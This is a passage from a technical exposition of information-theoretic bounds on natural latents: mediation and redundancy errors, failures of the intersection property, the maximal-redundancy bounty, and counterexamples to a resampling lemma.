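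The bound would be false if the blanket error were also counted only once. Let M and Λ be independent fair coins, let X1 be 1 if both are 1, and let X2 be 1 if at least one is. Mediation is exact, since either value of M fixes one of the observables. The redundancy errors are 0.1887 bits each and the blanket error is 0.5 bits, for a total of 0.8774 bits. But given M, the observables determine Λ, so the conclusion has an error of 1 bit. The coefficient of the blanket error must therefore be at least 1.245. I(Λ;X1,X2|M) satisfies the bound with a coefficient of 1 exactly when the four variables satisfy Ingleton's inequality, which is known to fail for some entropies.

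Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose bias is uniform between 0 and 1. Alice and Bob each flip it 1000 times and take the median of their flips, which is a single bit. M is the bias, and Λ is Alice's median. The two batches of flips are independent given the bias, and Λ is a function of Alice's flips, so three of the four errors are zero. The remaining error is the entropy of Alice's median given Bob's flips, which Wentworth and Lorell compute to be 0.058 bits. Nearly all of it comes from biases close to ½, where the two medians might disagree.

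They count this error twice and conclude that the bias screens off the median to within 0.12 bits, then leave reducing the bound to 0.058 bits as an exercise. The chain-rule bound gives 0.058 directly because the other redundancy error is zero. The actual error is the entropy of the median given the bias, about 0.041 bits. It is smaller because the bias predicts Alice's median better than another 1000 flips do.

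A reader of the 2023 post described trying to prove the theorem from memory with the graphoid axioms, the standard rules for manipulating independence statements. The attempt took two or three days and gave weaker bounds. The chain-rule proof is a few lines long, but the diagrams make it easier to see which terms to introduce.

### More than two observables

For n observables, the redundancy premise is that each Xᵢ adds nothing about Λ once all the others are known, with error εᵢ. The proof stitches one diagram for each observable, with the other observables merged into a single node. It then expands these nodes and combines all n diagrams with the Frankenstein rule. Each diagram uses the mediation and blanket premises again, so the simple bound is

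n · ε_med + ε₁ + … + εₙ + n · ε_blanket,

where ε_med is the error of the mediation diagram for all n observables. Wentworth and Lorell call their bound "somewhat unimpressive" because it grows with the size of the system. As before, subtracting what the final merge removes takes away one ε_med.

The improved bound cannot be tightened much further. Suppose n coin tosses are fair except that the total number of heads must be even. Let Λ be the list of all n results and M a constant. Any n − 1 of the coins determine the last one, so Λ is perfectly redundant. The blanket condition also holds exactly, and ε_med is 1 bit. But M contains none of the n − 1 bits in Λ, so the error of the conclusion is n − 1 bits, which equals the improved bound.

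The redundancy errors can also add up in full. Suppose Λ is a record of 1000 independent fair coins in which each result is recorded with probability 1/1000 and is otherwise left blank. Let M be a constant again. Each coin adds only 0.001 bits of information about Λ once the other coins are known, but together the coins carry 1 bit about it.

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the observables, for example by treating 1000 die rolls as two batches of 500. The two-observable bound then applies, which removes the factor of n from the mediation error. But grouping requires a stronger redundancy premise, which the two examples above don't satisfy. The unreliable record, for instance, has a redundancy error of half a bit for each batch.

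They expect grouping to give a much better bound for the die. Grouping helps when the mediation or blanket error is the main problem, but it can make the bound slightly worse when the error comes from redundancy. For example, take the exact bias of a coin as Λ, and suppose another latent mediates exactly between the flips. The redundancy errors of 1000 single flips are about 0.0007 bits each, or 0.72 bits in total. For two batches of 500, they are about half a bit each, or about one bit in total.

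### Why the latents need a blanket

Without the fourth premise, the theorem is false even for exact diagrams. For a counterexample, let X1 and Λ be independent fair coins, let X2 be a constant, and let M be the exclusive-or of X1 and Λ.

- Mediation is exact because X2 is constant.
- Both redundancy conditions are exact because the observables carry no information about Λ.
- The conclusion fails by 1 bit. Given M, X1 determines Λ.

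We can think of M as an encrypted copy of Λ, with X1 as the key. The pipe picture fails because M and the observables contain the information about Λ only in combination. The blanket error I(Λ;M|X1,X2) is 1 bit here, and replacing each coin with a string of k coin flips raises both errors to k bits.

M and Λ come from different people's models, and neither model includes a joint distribution of the two latents. Wentworth and Lorell usually make the blanket condition hold by redrawing one latent from its distribution given the observables. In the 2023 post, they instead assume that only the shared observables relate the two people's latents.

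A reader of that post asked where the proof used this assumption, and one of the authors answered that the stitching step needed it to exclude exclusive-or interactions. The reader then produced the diagram proof that exposed the faulty reordering rule. That proof introduced each missing latent at the bottom of the other latent's diagram and combined the results with the Frankenstein rule instead of stitching. This left an arrow between M and Λ, but the original proof adds that arrow anyway, so the blanket premise seemed unnecessary.

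Two observables are enough to show the mistake. We start from the exact diagram X1 → X2 → Λ and add M with arrows from all three variables. X2, Λ and M are now fully connected, and the reader's proof reversed the arrow Λ → M. But this arrow isn't covered, because X1 is a parent of M and not of Λ. Reversing it changes the error from I(Λ;X1|X2) to I(Λ;X1|X2,M), which in the encryption example is an increase from 0 to 1 bit.

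At this point in the chain-rule proof, we removed M from the conditions, which added ε_blanket to the error bound. The valid diagram proof reorders a similar group, but only after stitching has removed every arrow from X1 into the group.

### Drawing a variable twice

The theorem becomes simpler if Λ is nearly a function of each observable. We can write this condition as the diagram Λ ← X → Λ, where the two copies of Λ are always equal. If the diagram holds exactly, the copies are independent given X. A variable can only be independent of its own copy if it is constant, so Λ has one possible value for each value of X and is therefore a function of X.

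As we found earlier, this diagram's error is H(Λ|X). For the noisy copies, the diagram B ← A → B has an error of 0.0808 bits because its factorization lets the two copies of B flip independently.

Drawing a second copy of Λ can therefore add error. X → Λ holds for every distribution, but Λ ← X → Λ holds only to within H(Λ|X). A copy whose parent is Λ itself adds no error, because H(Λ|Λ) = 0.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* turns this into a rule called the *Dangly Bit Lemma*. If Λ ← X → Λ holds to within δ and some diagram containing X holds to within ε, then attaching a copy of Λ to that diagram as a child of X gives a new diagram that holds to within ε + δ. To prove it, let Z be all the other variables in the diagram. Attaching the copy raises the error by I(Λ;Z|X), which can't exceed H(Λ|X). The bound holds whatever Z contains, including an earlier copy of Λ or a variable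 that encrypts it.

### The deterministic version

The deterministic theorem is that M nearly determines Λ, with no blanket premise:

H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(Λ|X1) + H(Λ|X2).

The diagram proof starts from X1 ← M → X2 and uses the Dangly Bit Lemma twice, once for each observable. This gives

Λ ← X1 ← M → X2 → Λ,

with an error no larger than the right-hand side of the bound. Summing out X1 and X2 leaves Λ ← M → Λ, and marginalization adds no error.

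The chain rule gives the same constants. As in the stochastic proof,

I(Λ;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(Λ;X1|M,X2).

The left side equals H(Λ|M) − H(Λ|M,X1), and the last term on the right is at most H(Λ|M,X2). We get the theorem by moving H(Λ|M,X1) to the right and then dropping M from the conditioning in H(Λ|M,X1) and H(Λ|M,X2), which cannot decrease either entropy.

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell write the bound as ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red is an upper limit on both redundancy errors, so the constants match. These constants can't be made smaller. If X1 and X2 are independent fair coins, Λ is the pair (X1,X2) and M is a constant, then the mediation error is 0, each redundancy error is 1 bit, and H(Λ|M) is 2 bits, exactly the bound. If X1, X2 and Λ are instead all copies of one fair coin and M is still constant, the redundancy errors are 0, the mediation error and H(Λ|M) are both 1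 bit, and the bound is again exact.

The blanket premise isn't needed because the other premises bound its error. I(Λ;M|X1,X2) is at most H(Λ|X1,X2), which is no larger than either redundancy error. The encryption example doesn't contradict the deterministic theorem, since neither observable determines Λ in that example.

The paper states the theorem for n observables, each of which must determine Λ by itself. Any two of them are enough for the proof, so this bound doesn't grow with n. The paper says the bound for 1000 die rolls does scale with n, but a single roll comes nowhere near determining the bias. In that example, redundancy means that any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is the weaker condition from the stochastic version.

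The stochastic and deterministic errors differ by a single quantity, δ = H(Λ|X1,X2), which is the part of Λ that even both observables leave uncertain. H(Λ|X1) equals ε₂ + δ, and H(Λ|X2) equals ε₁ + δ, so the deterministic bound becomes

H(Λ|M) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂ + 2δ.

An addendum to *Natural Latents: The Math* takes a longer route, first applying the stochastic theorem and then using the observables' near-determination of the latents. With the chain-rule bound above, that route gives 3δ instead of 2δ. Either way, a stochastic natural latent that the observables nearly determine is also a deterministic one, with slightly larger errors. Whether we can always replace a noisier stochastic latent with a deterministic one is a much harder question.

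The deterministic theorem also has a converse. Each observable is an exact mediator, so if H(Λ|M) is at most δ for every exact mediator M, then H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are also at most δ. This is why the 2025 paper can claim that natural latents are the only ones with guaranteed translation. The first modeller doesn't know which mediator the second will choose, and it could be one of the observables.

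## Steps that depend on the intersection property

The proof that a mediator screens off a redundant latent keeps the two redundancy conditions separate and adds up their errors. If the diagrams are exact, the two conditions can be merged. When X1 and X2 each make the other useless for predicting Λ, Λ depends only on something that X1 and X2 have in common. But this step relies on the intersection property, which has no error bound.

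The *intersection property* is the rule that if A is independent of B given C, and independent of C given B, then A is independent of B and C together. In diagrams, it starts from B → C → A and C → B → A and removes every arrow into A. This keeps only those of A's parents that both diagrams share. The Frankenstein rule doesn't allow this, even when the diagrams share an order.

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the standard counterexample to the intersection property, in which A, B and C are copies of one coin flip. C already reveals A, so B adds nothing once C is known, and the same holds with B and C swapped. Both premises hold exactly, but if the coin is fair, B and C together give 1 bit of information about A, so A is not independent of them as the property would require.

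The property does hold if every combination of values of B and C is possible. The premises then imply

P(a|b) = P(a|b,c) = P(a|c)

for every b and c. The left side doesn't depend on c and the right side doesn't depend on b, so the middle can't depend on either.

Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, uses computer algebra to find all exact failures of the intersection property for three binary variables. For such variables, the property can fail only if B and C are always equal or always different.

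### Positive probabilities don't give a bound

All eight outcomes of the noisy copies have positive probability, but dropping both arrows into A still produces a much larger error than the two premise errors, as we found with the Frankenstein rule. Lowering the flip rate reduces the premise errors but increases the error in the conclusion.

| Flip rate | Error of each premise (bits) | I(A;B,C) (bits) | Conclusion divided by sum of premises |
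|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0595 | 0.9787 | 8.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.0094 | 0.9980 | 53 |
| 0.01% | 0.00127 | 0.9998 | 393 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0000194 | 0.999998 | about 26,000 |

As the flip rate δ goes to zero, each premise error also goes to zero, at a rate close to δ log(1/δ), while the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit. This rules out both a linear bound and a square-root bound. If we replace each coin with a string of k coins, the conclusion's error approaches k bits, and a low enough flip rate still makes the premise errors as small as we like.

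Requiring every probability to be positive excludes the three identical coins but not distributions arbitrarily close to them. The errors change continuously with the probabilities, so these distributions have nearly the same errors as the identical coins, which are 0, 0 and 1.

According to *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* (2013), intersection is the only one of the graphoid properties that can fail for a probability distribution. The main ones that always hold are consequences of the chain rule,

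I(A;B,C|D) = I(A;B|D) + I(A;C|B,D),

so they survive approximation with K = 1. The chain rule also identifies what the intersection property leaves out:

I(A;B,C) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;C|B) + [ I(B;C) − I(B;C|A) ].

The premises bound the first two terms on the right but not the bracket, which is 0.8597 bits for the noisy copies. Since the bracket is at most I(B;C), we can repair the rule by adding a third premise, that B and C are nearly independent. The conclusion's error is then at most the sum of the three premise errors. For two observables and a latent, this means a nearly redundant latent can't carry much more information about the observables than they share with each other.

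Another repair is to put a lower limit on the probabilities. If each pair of values of B and C has probability at least m, then I(A;B,C) is at most K times the sum of the two premise errors, with

K = 8 · (2 + ln(1/m)) / m.

The proof uses the Hellinger distance, the square root of Σ(√p − √q)², which obeys the triangle inequality and whose square is at most the KL divergence in natural logarithms. The premises make the distribution of A given b and c close to its distribution given b alone and to its distribution given c alone. Four such steps connect any pair of values (b, c) to any other, so all these distributions are close to each other and to their average, P(A). None of them exceeds P(A) by more than a factor of 1/m, so a standard inequality converts Hellinger distance back into KL divergence with an extra factor of 2 + ln(1/m).

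This K depends on the distribution, but the bound will still be useful for checking a counterexample below.

### The common part of two observables

Natural-latent arguments use a more general version of the intersection property. Suppose both redundancy errors are zero. Draw a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, and shade the cells whose combinations are possible. In every shaded cell,

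P(Λ|x1) = P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x2).

All the shaded cells in the same row therefore give the same distribution for Λ, as do all the shaded cells in the same column. *Generating Graphoids from Generalised Conditional Probability* compares moving between these cells to moving a rook in chess that may stop only on shaded cells. Every cell the rook can reach gives the same distribution for Λ as the cell it started from.

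The cells that the rook can reach from one another form a block. If we reorder the rows and columns, the blocks line up along the diagonal. No row or column crosses two blocks, so either observable is enough to identify the block. Call the block's label G. Everything that Λ tells us about the observables passes through G:

I(Λ;X1,X2|G) = 0.

Information theorists sometimes call this the *double Markov property*, a name Boege traces to an exercise in a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*, give a short proof that instead groups two values of an observable if both give the same distribution for the latent. These groups depend on the latent and may combine several blocks. Because the blocks depend only on the observables, one G works for every redundant latent.

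For example, let each observable contain a shared coin S and a private coin. The table has four rows and four columns, and its shaded cells form two blocks of four, one for each value of S. Let Λ be a report of S that is wrong 10% of the time, with mistakes independent of everything else. Both redundancy errors are zero. Neither observable determines Λ, but Λ depends on them only through S.

G is also the most informative variable that we can compute both from X1 alone and from X2 alone. Any such variable keeps its value when the rook moves along a row, because X1 doesn't change, and when the rook moves along a column, because X2 doesn't change. So it can't vary within a block. The entropy of G is the *Gács–Körner common information* of the two observables.

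If there is only one block, G is constant and Λ is independent of the observables, so the intersection property holds even if some cells are impossible. If there are two or more blocks, the property fails for at least one latent, G itself. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence and its Application to Causal Discovery* (2014) derives a similar necessary and sufficient condition for variables with continuous densities.

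Hayashi and Zhao work on proofs that Gaussian distributions optimize some quantity. In such proofs, the double Markov property helps show what follows when an inequality holds with equality. The premises are then exact, so it doesn't matter that the property lacks an error bound.

### How noise removes the common part

In the noisy copies, all four cells of the table for B and C have positive probability. The cell (0,1), with probability 0.0099, shares a row with (0,0) and a column with (1,1), so the table has only one block. The Gács–Körner common information is therefore zero, although B and C have 0.8597 bits of mutual information. When the flip rate is exactly zero, the table has two blocks and the common information is 1 bit, but it drops to zero at any positive flip rate.

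A is a nearly redundant latent for these observables and carries 0.9787 bits of information about them. A constant can't transmit any of that information, so the double Markov property has no linear error bound either.

A table can also have a single block when almost all of its cells are impossible. Let X1 be one of 1000 positions around a circle, all equally likely, and let X2 be either the same position or the next one, with equal probability. Each row has only two shaded cells, and X1 and X2 share log 1000 − 1 = 8.97 bits. But the shaded cells form a staircase that the rook can follow through the whole table, so they all belong to one block.

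Let Λ be the half of the circle that contains X1. X2 determines Λ except at the two boundaries between the halves, and X1 always determines it, so the redundancy errors are 0.002 and 0 bits, respectively. Λ still carries 1 bit of information about the observables. On a larger circle, the nonzero error would be smaller.

In the noisy copies, B itself can replace the common part. C determines B to within 0.1403 bits, and B carries all but I(A;C|B) = 0.0595 bits of A's information about the observables. Ignoring the rare cells where B and C differ also leads to B, because the table then has two blocks, one for each value of B.

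### The maximal-redundancy bounty

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, ask whether such a substitute always exists. For any two observables and any ε, they want a latent Ω that meets three conditions:

- Ω is redundant, so I(Ω;X1|X2) and I(Ω;X2|X1) are small.
- Ω is maximal. For every latent Γ whose redundancy errors are at most ε, I(Γ;X1,X2|Ω) is small.
- Ω is nearly a function of the observables, so H(Ω|X1,X2) is small.

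"Small" means a fixed multiple of ε, ideally about 2ε or 3ε, and the bound has to hold for both large and small ε. In the exact case, the block label G meets all three conditions by the argument above, but this proof doesn't extend easily to approximate redundancy.

A commenter suggested taking all the redundant latents together as Ω. One of the post's authors replied that this works in the exact case. But in the approximate case, each latent may contain a little noise of its own, and the collection would then have much more entropy given the observables than any single latent.

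Setting Ω = X1 comes closer to working. X1 is a function of the observables, and it is maximal to within ε because I(Γ;X1,X2|X1) equals Γ's redundancy error, I(Γ;X2|X1). But X1 may not be redundant, because I(X1;X1|X2) = H(X1|X2) can be large. X2 has the same problem, because H(X2|X1) can be large. The open question was whether we can always remove the unshared part of an observable without losing much of the shared part.

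Another reader sketched a counterexample made of many independent noisy pairs. Let X1 be a string of n fair coins, and let X2 be a copy of X1 in which each coin is flipped independently with probability p. Each coin in X1 is a redundant latent by itself, and for p = 1% its redundancy errors are 0.0808 and 0 bits. A maximal Ω has to nearly determine all n coins, so the reader expected the small redundancy errors to add up and exceed any fixed multiple of 0.0808 bits once n is large enough.

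The reader did not prove that no Ω could keep the shared part of each coin and discard the rest with almost no error. They thought this was obviously impossible, but that proving it might be annoying.

The bound for pairs with probability at least m fills the gap. Suppose Ω leaves at most half a bit of uncertainty about each coin in X1. It then carries at least half a bit about each pair of coins. By the bound, Ω's two redundancy errors on a single pair add up to at least 1/(2K), where m is p/2. Because the pairs are independent of each other, the chain rule gives

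I(Ω;X1|X2) ≥ Σⱼ I(Ω;X1ⱼ|X2ⱼ),

where X1ⱼ and X2ⱼ are the coins in pair j, and the same holds with X1 and X2 swapped. The total redundancy error of Ω is therefore at least n/(2K).

By this crude estimate, it takes about 23,000 pairs to force a total error of 1 bit when p = 1%, but ε stays at 0.0808 however many pairs we add. So either Ω's redundancy error grows without limit as we add pairs, or Ω leaves more than half a bit of uncertainty about some coin. The argument works for every positive p, and ε goes to zero with p, so even a nonlinear bound that goes to zero with ε is impossible. The answer to the bounty question as posed is therefore no, and the argument doesn't use the third condition.

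A later proposal uses erasures instead of flips. X1 is again a string of n fair coins, and X2 is the same string, except that with probability ε it is completely blank. Each coin in X1 has redundancy errors of ε and 0. Taking X1 as Ω gives a redundancy error of nε. Taking X2 as Ω gives a redundancy error equal to the entropy of an event with probability ε, which is roughly ε log(1/ε). As ε shrinks, this eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of ε.

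Suppose some other Ω avoids this, with all its errors at most Cε for a fixed C. When X2 is blank, Ω can carry at most C bits about the whole string, so for large n, guesses based on Ω get about half the coins wrong. Averaged over all cases, though, those guesses are almost always right. Comparing them with X1 therefore reveals most of the blanks, which makes I(Ω;X2|X1) at least roughly ε log(1/ε). This example also rules out a linear bound, but it is a weaker counterexample than the noisy pairs because X2 still meets all three conditions with errors that vanish as ε does.

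The reader who proposed the noisy pairs also suggested judging a latent by the fraction of its entropy that the observables share, instead of by a fixed number of bits. In the example with p = 1%, X1 as a whole would then count as about 92% shared, however long the string is. The reader also guessed that the original claim might hold for observables with a sparse, hierarchical structure, but gave no proof of either idea.

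The bounty post still offers $500. It offered another $500 for an earlier conjecture that a positive answer would also have settled. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that $500 themselves in August 2025 with the proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, before the invalid step was discovered.

### Premises that avoid the step

We don't need the intersection property if each observable nearly determines Λ, because there is then no common part to extract. The deterministic theorem from the previous section assumes that H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are small, and its proof then needs only the chain rule.

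The maximal latent still fails when the latents are deterministic. Each coin in the noisy-pairs counterexample is an exact function of X1 and has an entropy of 0.0808 bits given X2. So a proof can safely use any one of these latents, but it can't combine them all into a single latent that is nearly redundant.

Adding a mediation premise supplies the term that the redundancy conditions leave out. Let G be any variable that we can compute exactly from either observable. Applying the earlier chain-rule identity given G yields

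I(Λ;X1,X2|G) ≤ I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(X1;X2|G).

The last term is the mediation error of G. If the redundancy errors are exactly zero and G is the block label, the left side is zero whether or not G mediates. If redundancy is only approximate, we need the mediation term. For the noisy copies, G is a constant, and the bound is 0.0595 + 0.0595 + 0.8597 = 0.9787 bits, which equals the left side.

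The mediator theorem extends this to mediators that aren't functions of the observables, but the bound then includes the blanket error. It follows that a latent that is both redundant and a mediator is maximal. If its mediation error is ε_med, it screens off every latent Γ whose redundancy errors are at most ε, with an error of at most ε_med + 2ε, provided the two latents are independent given the observables. Wentworth and Lorell state the deterministic version as a corollary in their 2025 paper. The noisy pairs are consistent with this result because no latent for those long strings has both a small mediation error and small redundancy errors.

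The conjecture about replacing a stochastic latent with a deterministic one also assumes mediation. Alfred and Jeremy found the flaw in the August 2025 proof, then searched numerically for counterexamples. The largest ratio they found between the best deterministic total error and the best stochastic total error was about 1.82.

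## Replacing the distribution: resampling a latent and comparing two models

Every rule so far keeps a single distribution P, and the errors in the premises and the conclusion are all averages over P. Some proofs about latents need to replace P. Another person's model may make slightly different predictions about the observables, or a proof may replace a latent with one drawn by a simpler recipe. The conclusion's error is then an average over a different distribution, in which outcomes that were rare under P may be common.

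This causes trouble because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. P can be far from R even when P is near Q and Q is near R, so proofs that assume something like the triangle inequality can fail very badly.

### Transfer from an approximate model

Factorization transfer says that if Q satisfies a diagram exactly, P satisfies it to within D(P‖Q). Now suppose Q satisfies the diagram only approximately.

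Let X1 and X2 both be blank unless a rare event occurs, in which case both contain the same random string of 2²⁰ (about a million) bits. The event has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under Q and 2⁻¹⁰ under P. The diagram has no arrow between X1 and X2, so its error is I(X1;X2).

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | 0.0865 |
| Error of the diagram under Q | about 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| Error of the diagram under P | 1,024.01 |

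To see what goes wrong, let R be the product that the diagram prescribes for Q, which is Q(X1) · Q(X2). R satisfies the diagram exactly, so P's error is at most

D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + E[log(Q/R)],

where the average is over P. Q's error is the average of the same logarithm over Q. When the strings appear, log(Q/R) is slightly more than a million bits. Q's average gives this a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but P's average gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰.

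A nonlinear bound is impossible too. If the event has probability 2⁻ᵐ under P and 2⁻¹⁰ᵐ under Q, and the string has 2²ᵐ bits, then as m grows, D(P‖Q) and Q's error both go to zero, while P's error grows like 2ᵐ.

The step becomes safe if we can limit how much more likely P makes any outcome. If P never gives an outcome more than c times its probability under Q, then

error under P ≤ 2c · (error under Q) + 3 · D(P‖Q).

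To prove this, we write Q as a mixture that samples from P with probability t = 1/(2c) and from another distribution otherwise. Let T record which distribution the sample came from. By the chain rule, conditioning every term of Q's error on T raises the total by at most the mutual information between T and all the variables. This information is below 3t · D(P‖Q) because the ratio is limited. P contributes t times its own error to the conditional total, so dividing by t gives the bound.

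In the example, c is 2⁹⁰ and the bound is about 2,048 bits, only twice the true error. The factor c therefore reflects a real increase in the error, not just a loose proof.

### Two agents with slightly different predictions

The theorems about translating latents assume that both modellers make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) examines what happens if the predictions only nearly agree.

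The counterexample is a channel that carries a million bits. Under P₀, the output X2 equals the random input X1. Under Q₀, the hardware is so bad that the two are independent. The first agent's model P puts probability 2⁻⁵⁰ on Q₀ and the rest on P₀. The second agent's model Q puts probability 2⁻⁵⁰ on P₀ and the rest on Q₀. About 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's view into the other's, so D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are both about 50 bits.

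Under P, X1 itself is a good natural latent. It mediates exactly, X2 determines it to within about a billionth of a bit, and it contains a million bits about the channel. Under Q, a constant, which contains no information about the channel, is a good natural latent because it is exactly redundant and its mediation error is also about a billionth of a bit.

Suppose the channel has N bits and the mixing probability is 2⁻ᴹ. Then the errors of both latents are about N · 2⁻ᴹ bits, and the divergence between the models is about M bits. (The post's general statement puts the divergence at about 2⁻ᴹ, which doesn't fit its own calculation of 50 bits.) N can be much larger than M while both errors stay tiny, so a linear bound on the difference between the latents is impossible.

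*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) connects this to the fragility of the Gács–Körner common part. X1 and X2 have a million bits in common under P₀, but every pair of strings is possible under P, so the common part there is a constant.

Some readers of the 2024 post doubted that this was a problem. One compared it to a new paper with a decisive experiment, which might contain little information but should still change how researchers divide their subject. Another argued that the two agents live in very different worlds, and that models trained on similar data would probably not differ in this way.

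The same problem occurs with models that disagree by much less than 50 bits. In the earlier example with the rare event, D(P‖Q) is 0.0865 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.0014 bits. An agent with model Q can ignore the strings and use a constant latent, with an error of about 2⁻⁸⁰ bits. An agent with model P can use X1, which is exactly natural and contains about 1,024 bits on average.

One remedy is to require a latent to stay natural when the model changes. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) shows that if a latent is approximately natural for a weighted mixture of several models, and remains so when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each model. In the channel example, neither agent's latent meets this condition, since each stops being natural when the weights favour the other agent's model.

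Another remedy is to choose the latent by a fixed procedure. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) redraws every observable simultaneously, each from its distribution given all the others, and uses the redrawn values as the latent. The purpose was to find a natural latent without guessing, and the resulting latent's errors are competitive with the best possible.

In the channel example, the two agents' redrawn latents still differ by about a million bits in how much information they contain. But the agents largely agree about what each value means, because their predictions about X1 and X2 given the latent's value differ by only about 100 bits on average.

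An addition to the 2024 post gives a general bound on this difference, and the bound grows with the number of observables, n. The chain rule gives a bound of (n + 1) · D(P‖Q), because the divergence between the two agents' joint distributions of old and redrawn observables is D(P‖Q) plus one term for each redrawn observable, each at most D(P‖Q). For the channel, this bound is about 150 bits.

### Redrawing a latent from one observable

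A simpler kind of resampling starts with a latent Λ that is already approximately redundant, and replaces it with a new latent Λ′ drawn from P(Λ|X2). The recipe ignores X1, so the new joint distribution is

S = P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X2),

with Λ′ in the place of Λ. Λ′ satisfies X1 → X2 → Λ′ exactly, because X1 can't tell us anything about Λ′ beyond what X2 does. We would also like X2 → X1 → Λ′ to hold approximately. This seems plausible, since X1 and X2 contained nearly the same information about Λ to begin with.

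In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed to prove that if both of Λ's redundancy errors are at most ε and every outcome has positive probability, then the redundancy errors of Λ′ are at most 9ε. They used this result in their proof that a stochastic natural latent can be replaced with a deterministic one.

Their proof has three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with probability p and is blank otherwise. This multiplies all the redundancy errors by p, before and after resampling, so a counterexample with large errors would imply one with arbitrarily small errors. It is therefore enough to prove the claim for tiny errors.
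2. When KL divergence is tiny, approximate it by twice the squared Hellinger distance.
3. Hellinger distance obeys the triangle inequality. Three short hops lead from P(Λ|X2) to P(Λ|X1,X2), then to P(Λ|X1), and finally to the distribution of Λ′ given X1. Each hop has length at most √(ε/2), so twice the square of the total is at most 9ε.

The second step is wrong. The approximation requires the ratio of the two distributions' probabilities for each outcome to be close to 1. The first step makes both probabilities smaller but leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, suppose one distribution gives an outcome probability z and the other gives it z/100. As z shrinks, the KL divergence goes to zero but stays about 2.2 times the supposed approximation.

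Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood reported the mistake in October 2025, in a comment under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They had found a distribution in which the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. At first they took this result for a rounding error, and one of them spent a day looking for a bug before they checked it with symbolic arithmetic. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar numerical results and also dismissed them as rounding errors.

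### The counterexample

After checking the comment, Wentworth and Lorell worked with a family of distributions that has parameters a, b, c, d and r. When b = 10c and c goes to zero, the new redundancy error divided by the sum of the two old ones approaches 5(r + 1)/11. Since r can be any size, this rules out every linear bound. One arrangement of the parameters that gives this limit is:

| X1 | X2 | Probability with Λ = 0 | Probability with Λ = 1 |
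|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a | a |
| 0 | 1 | c | c |
| 1 | 0 | r · b | b |
| 1 | 1 | d | c |

The parameters are a = 0.25, b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ and r = 20 million, with d making up the rest. The observables are then almost always equal. When both are 0, Λ is a fair coin, and when both are 1, Λ is almost certainly 0.

The problem comes from the rare case where X1 is 1 and X2 is 0. Λ is nearly always 0 in that case, as expected given X1. Given X2 alone, Λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so predicting Λ from X2 gives an error of about one bit. But Λ′ is sampled from the distribution given X2, so it is 1 half the time. That value is almost impossible given X1, so predicting Λ′ from X1 gives an error of hundreds of bits whenever it occurs.

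The limiting ratio for r = 20 million is about 9.1 million, but the ratio gets close to this limit only when c is far below 2 to the power of −20 million. At the values of b and c above, this arrangement gives a ratio of about 137, which is still far more than 9.

These distributions have a large mediation error, so they leave open whether resampling works for latents that also mediate. Wentworth and Lorell's original numerical tests suggested that the new error was at most about the sum of all three old errors. Gillen and Harwood reported counterexamples to this bound, including one in which the ratio of new to old error goes to infinity.

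A fire alarm is a simple example of this kind. Let X1 be the location of a fire, or "none", and let X2 be the location the alarm reports, or "none". There is a fire with probability η, and the alarm then reports it correctly. There is a false alarm with probability η too. Fires and false alarms are each equally likely at any of the 2ᵏ possible locations.

If Λ is X1, it mediates exactly, and X2 gives no information about Λ beyond what X1 gives. The only error is I(Λ;X1|X2) = H(X1|X2) = 2η bits, because a report leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether the fire is real.

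When there is a report, Λ′ is the reported location half the time and "none" the other half. So with probability η/2, there is a false alarm and Λ′ is its location. This value has probability ½ given X2, but only about (η/2) · 2⁻ᵏ given X1, which is "none". The log ratio of these probabilities is about k + log(1/η) bits, and the new redundancy error is roughly η/2 times that.

For η = 2⁻¹⁰, the exact values are:

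| k | Sum of the original errors (bits) | I(Λ′;X2∣X1) (bits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00195 | 0.0051 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.00195 | 0.0149 | 7.6 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.00195 | 512 | about 262,000 |

The last row needs far more locations than any city has, but X1 and X2 could be long files instead. The mediation error was zero for Λ, and in every row it rises to equal the new redundancy error.

This rules out nonlinear bounds as well. If η goes to zero and k grows like 1/η², the original errors vanish and the new ones grow without limit. Requiring every probability to be positive doesn't restore a bound, because we can give the missing outcomes probabilities so small that the errors barely change.

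Redrawing Λ from X1 would have changed nothing in this example, since Λ equals X1. But if we combine two independent copies of the example, swapping X1 and X2 in the second, resampling from either observable fails. In the simple version, the original latent is already nearly a function of each observable, so the example refutes the resampling step but not the theorem that relied on it.

### What a chain of factorizations preserves

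While looking for a repair, Wentworth and Lorell proved a related inequality. Let Q now be the distribution we get by redrawing Λ from X1 instead of X2,

Q = P(X1,X2) · P(Λ|X1).

Let R be the result of redrawing twice, first from X2 and then from X1, so that

R = P(X1,X2) · S(Λ|X1).

The inequality is

D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

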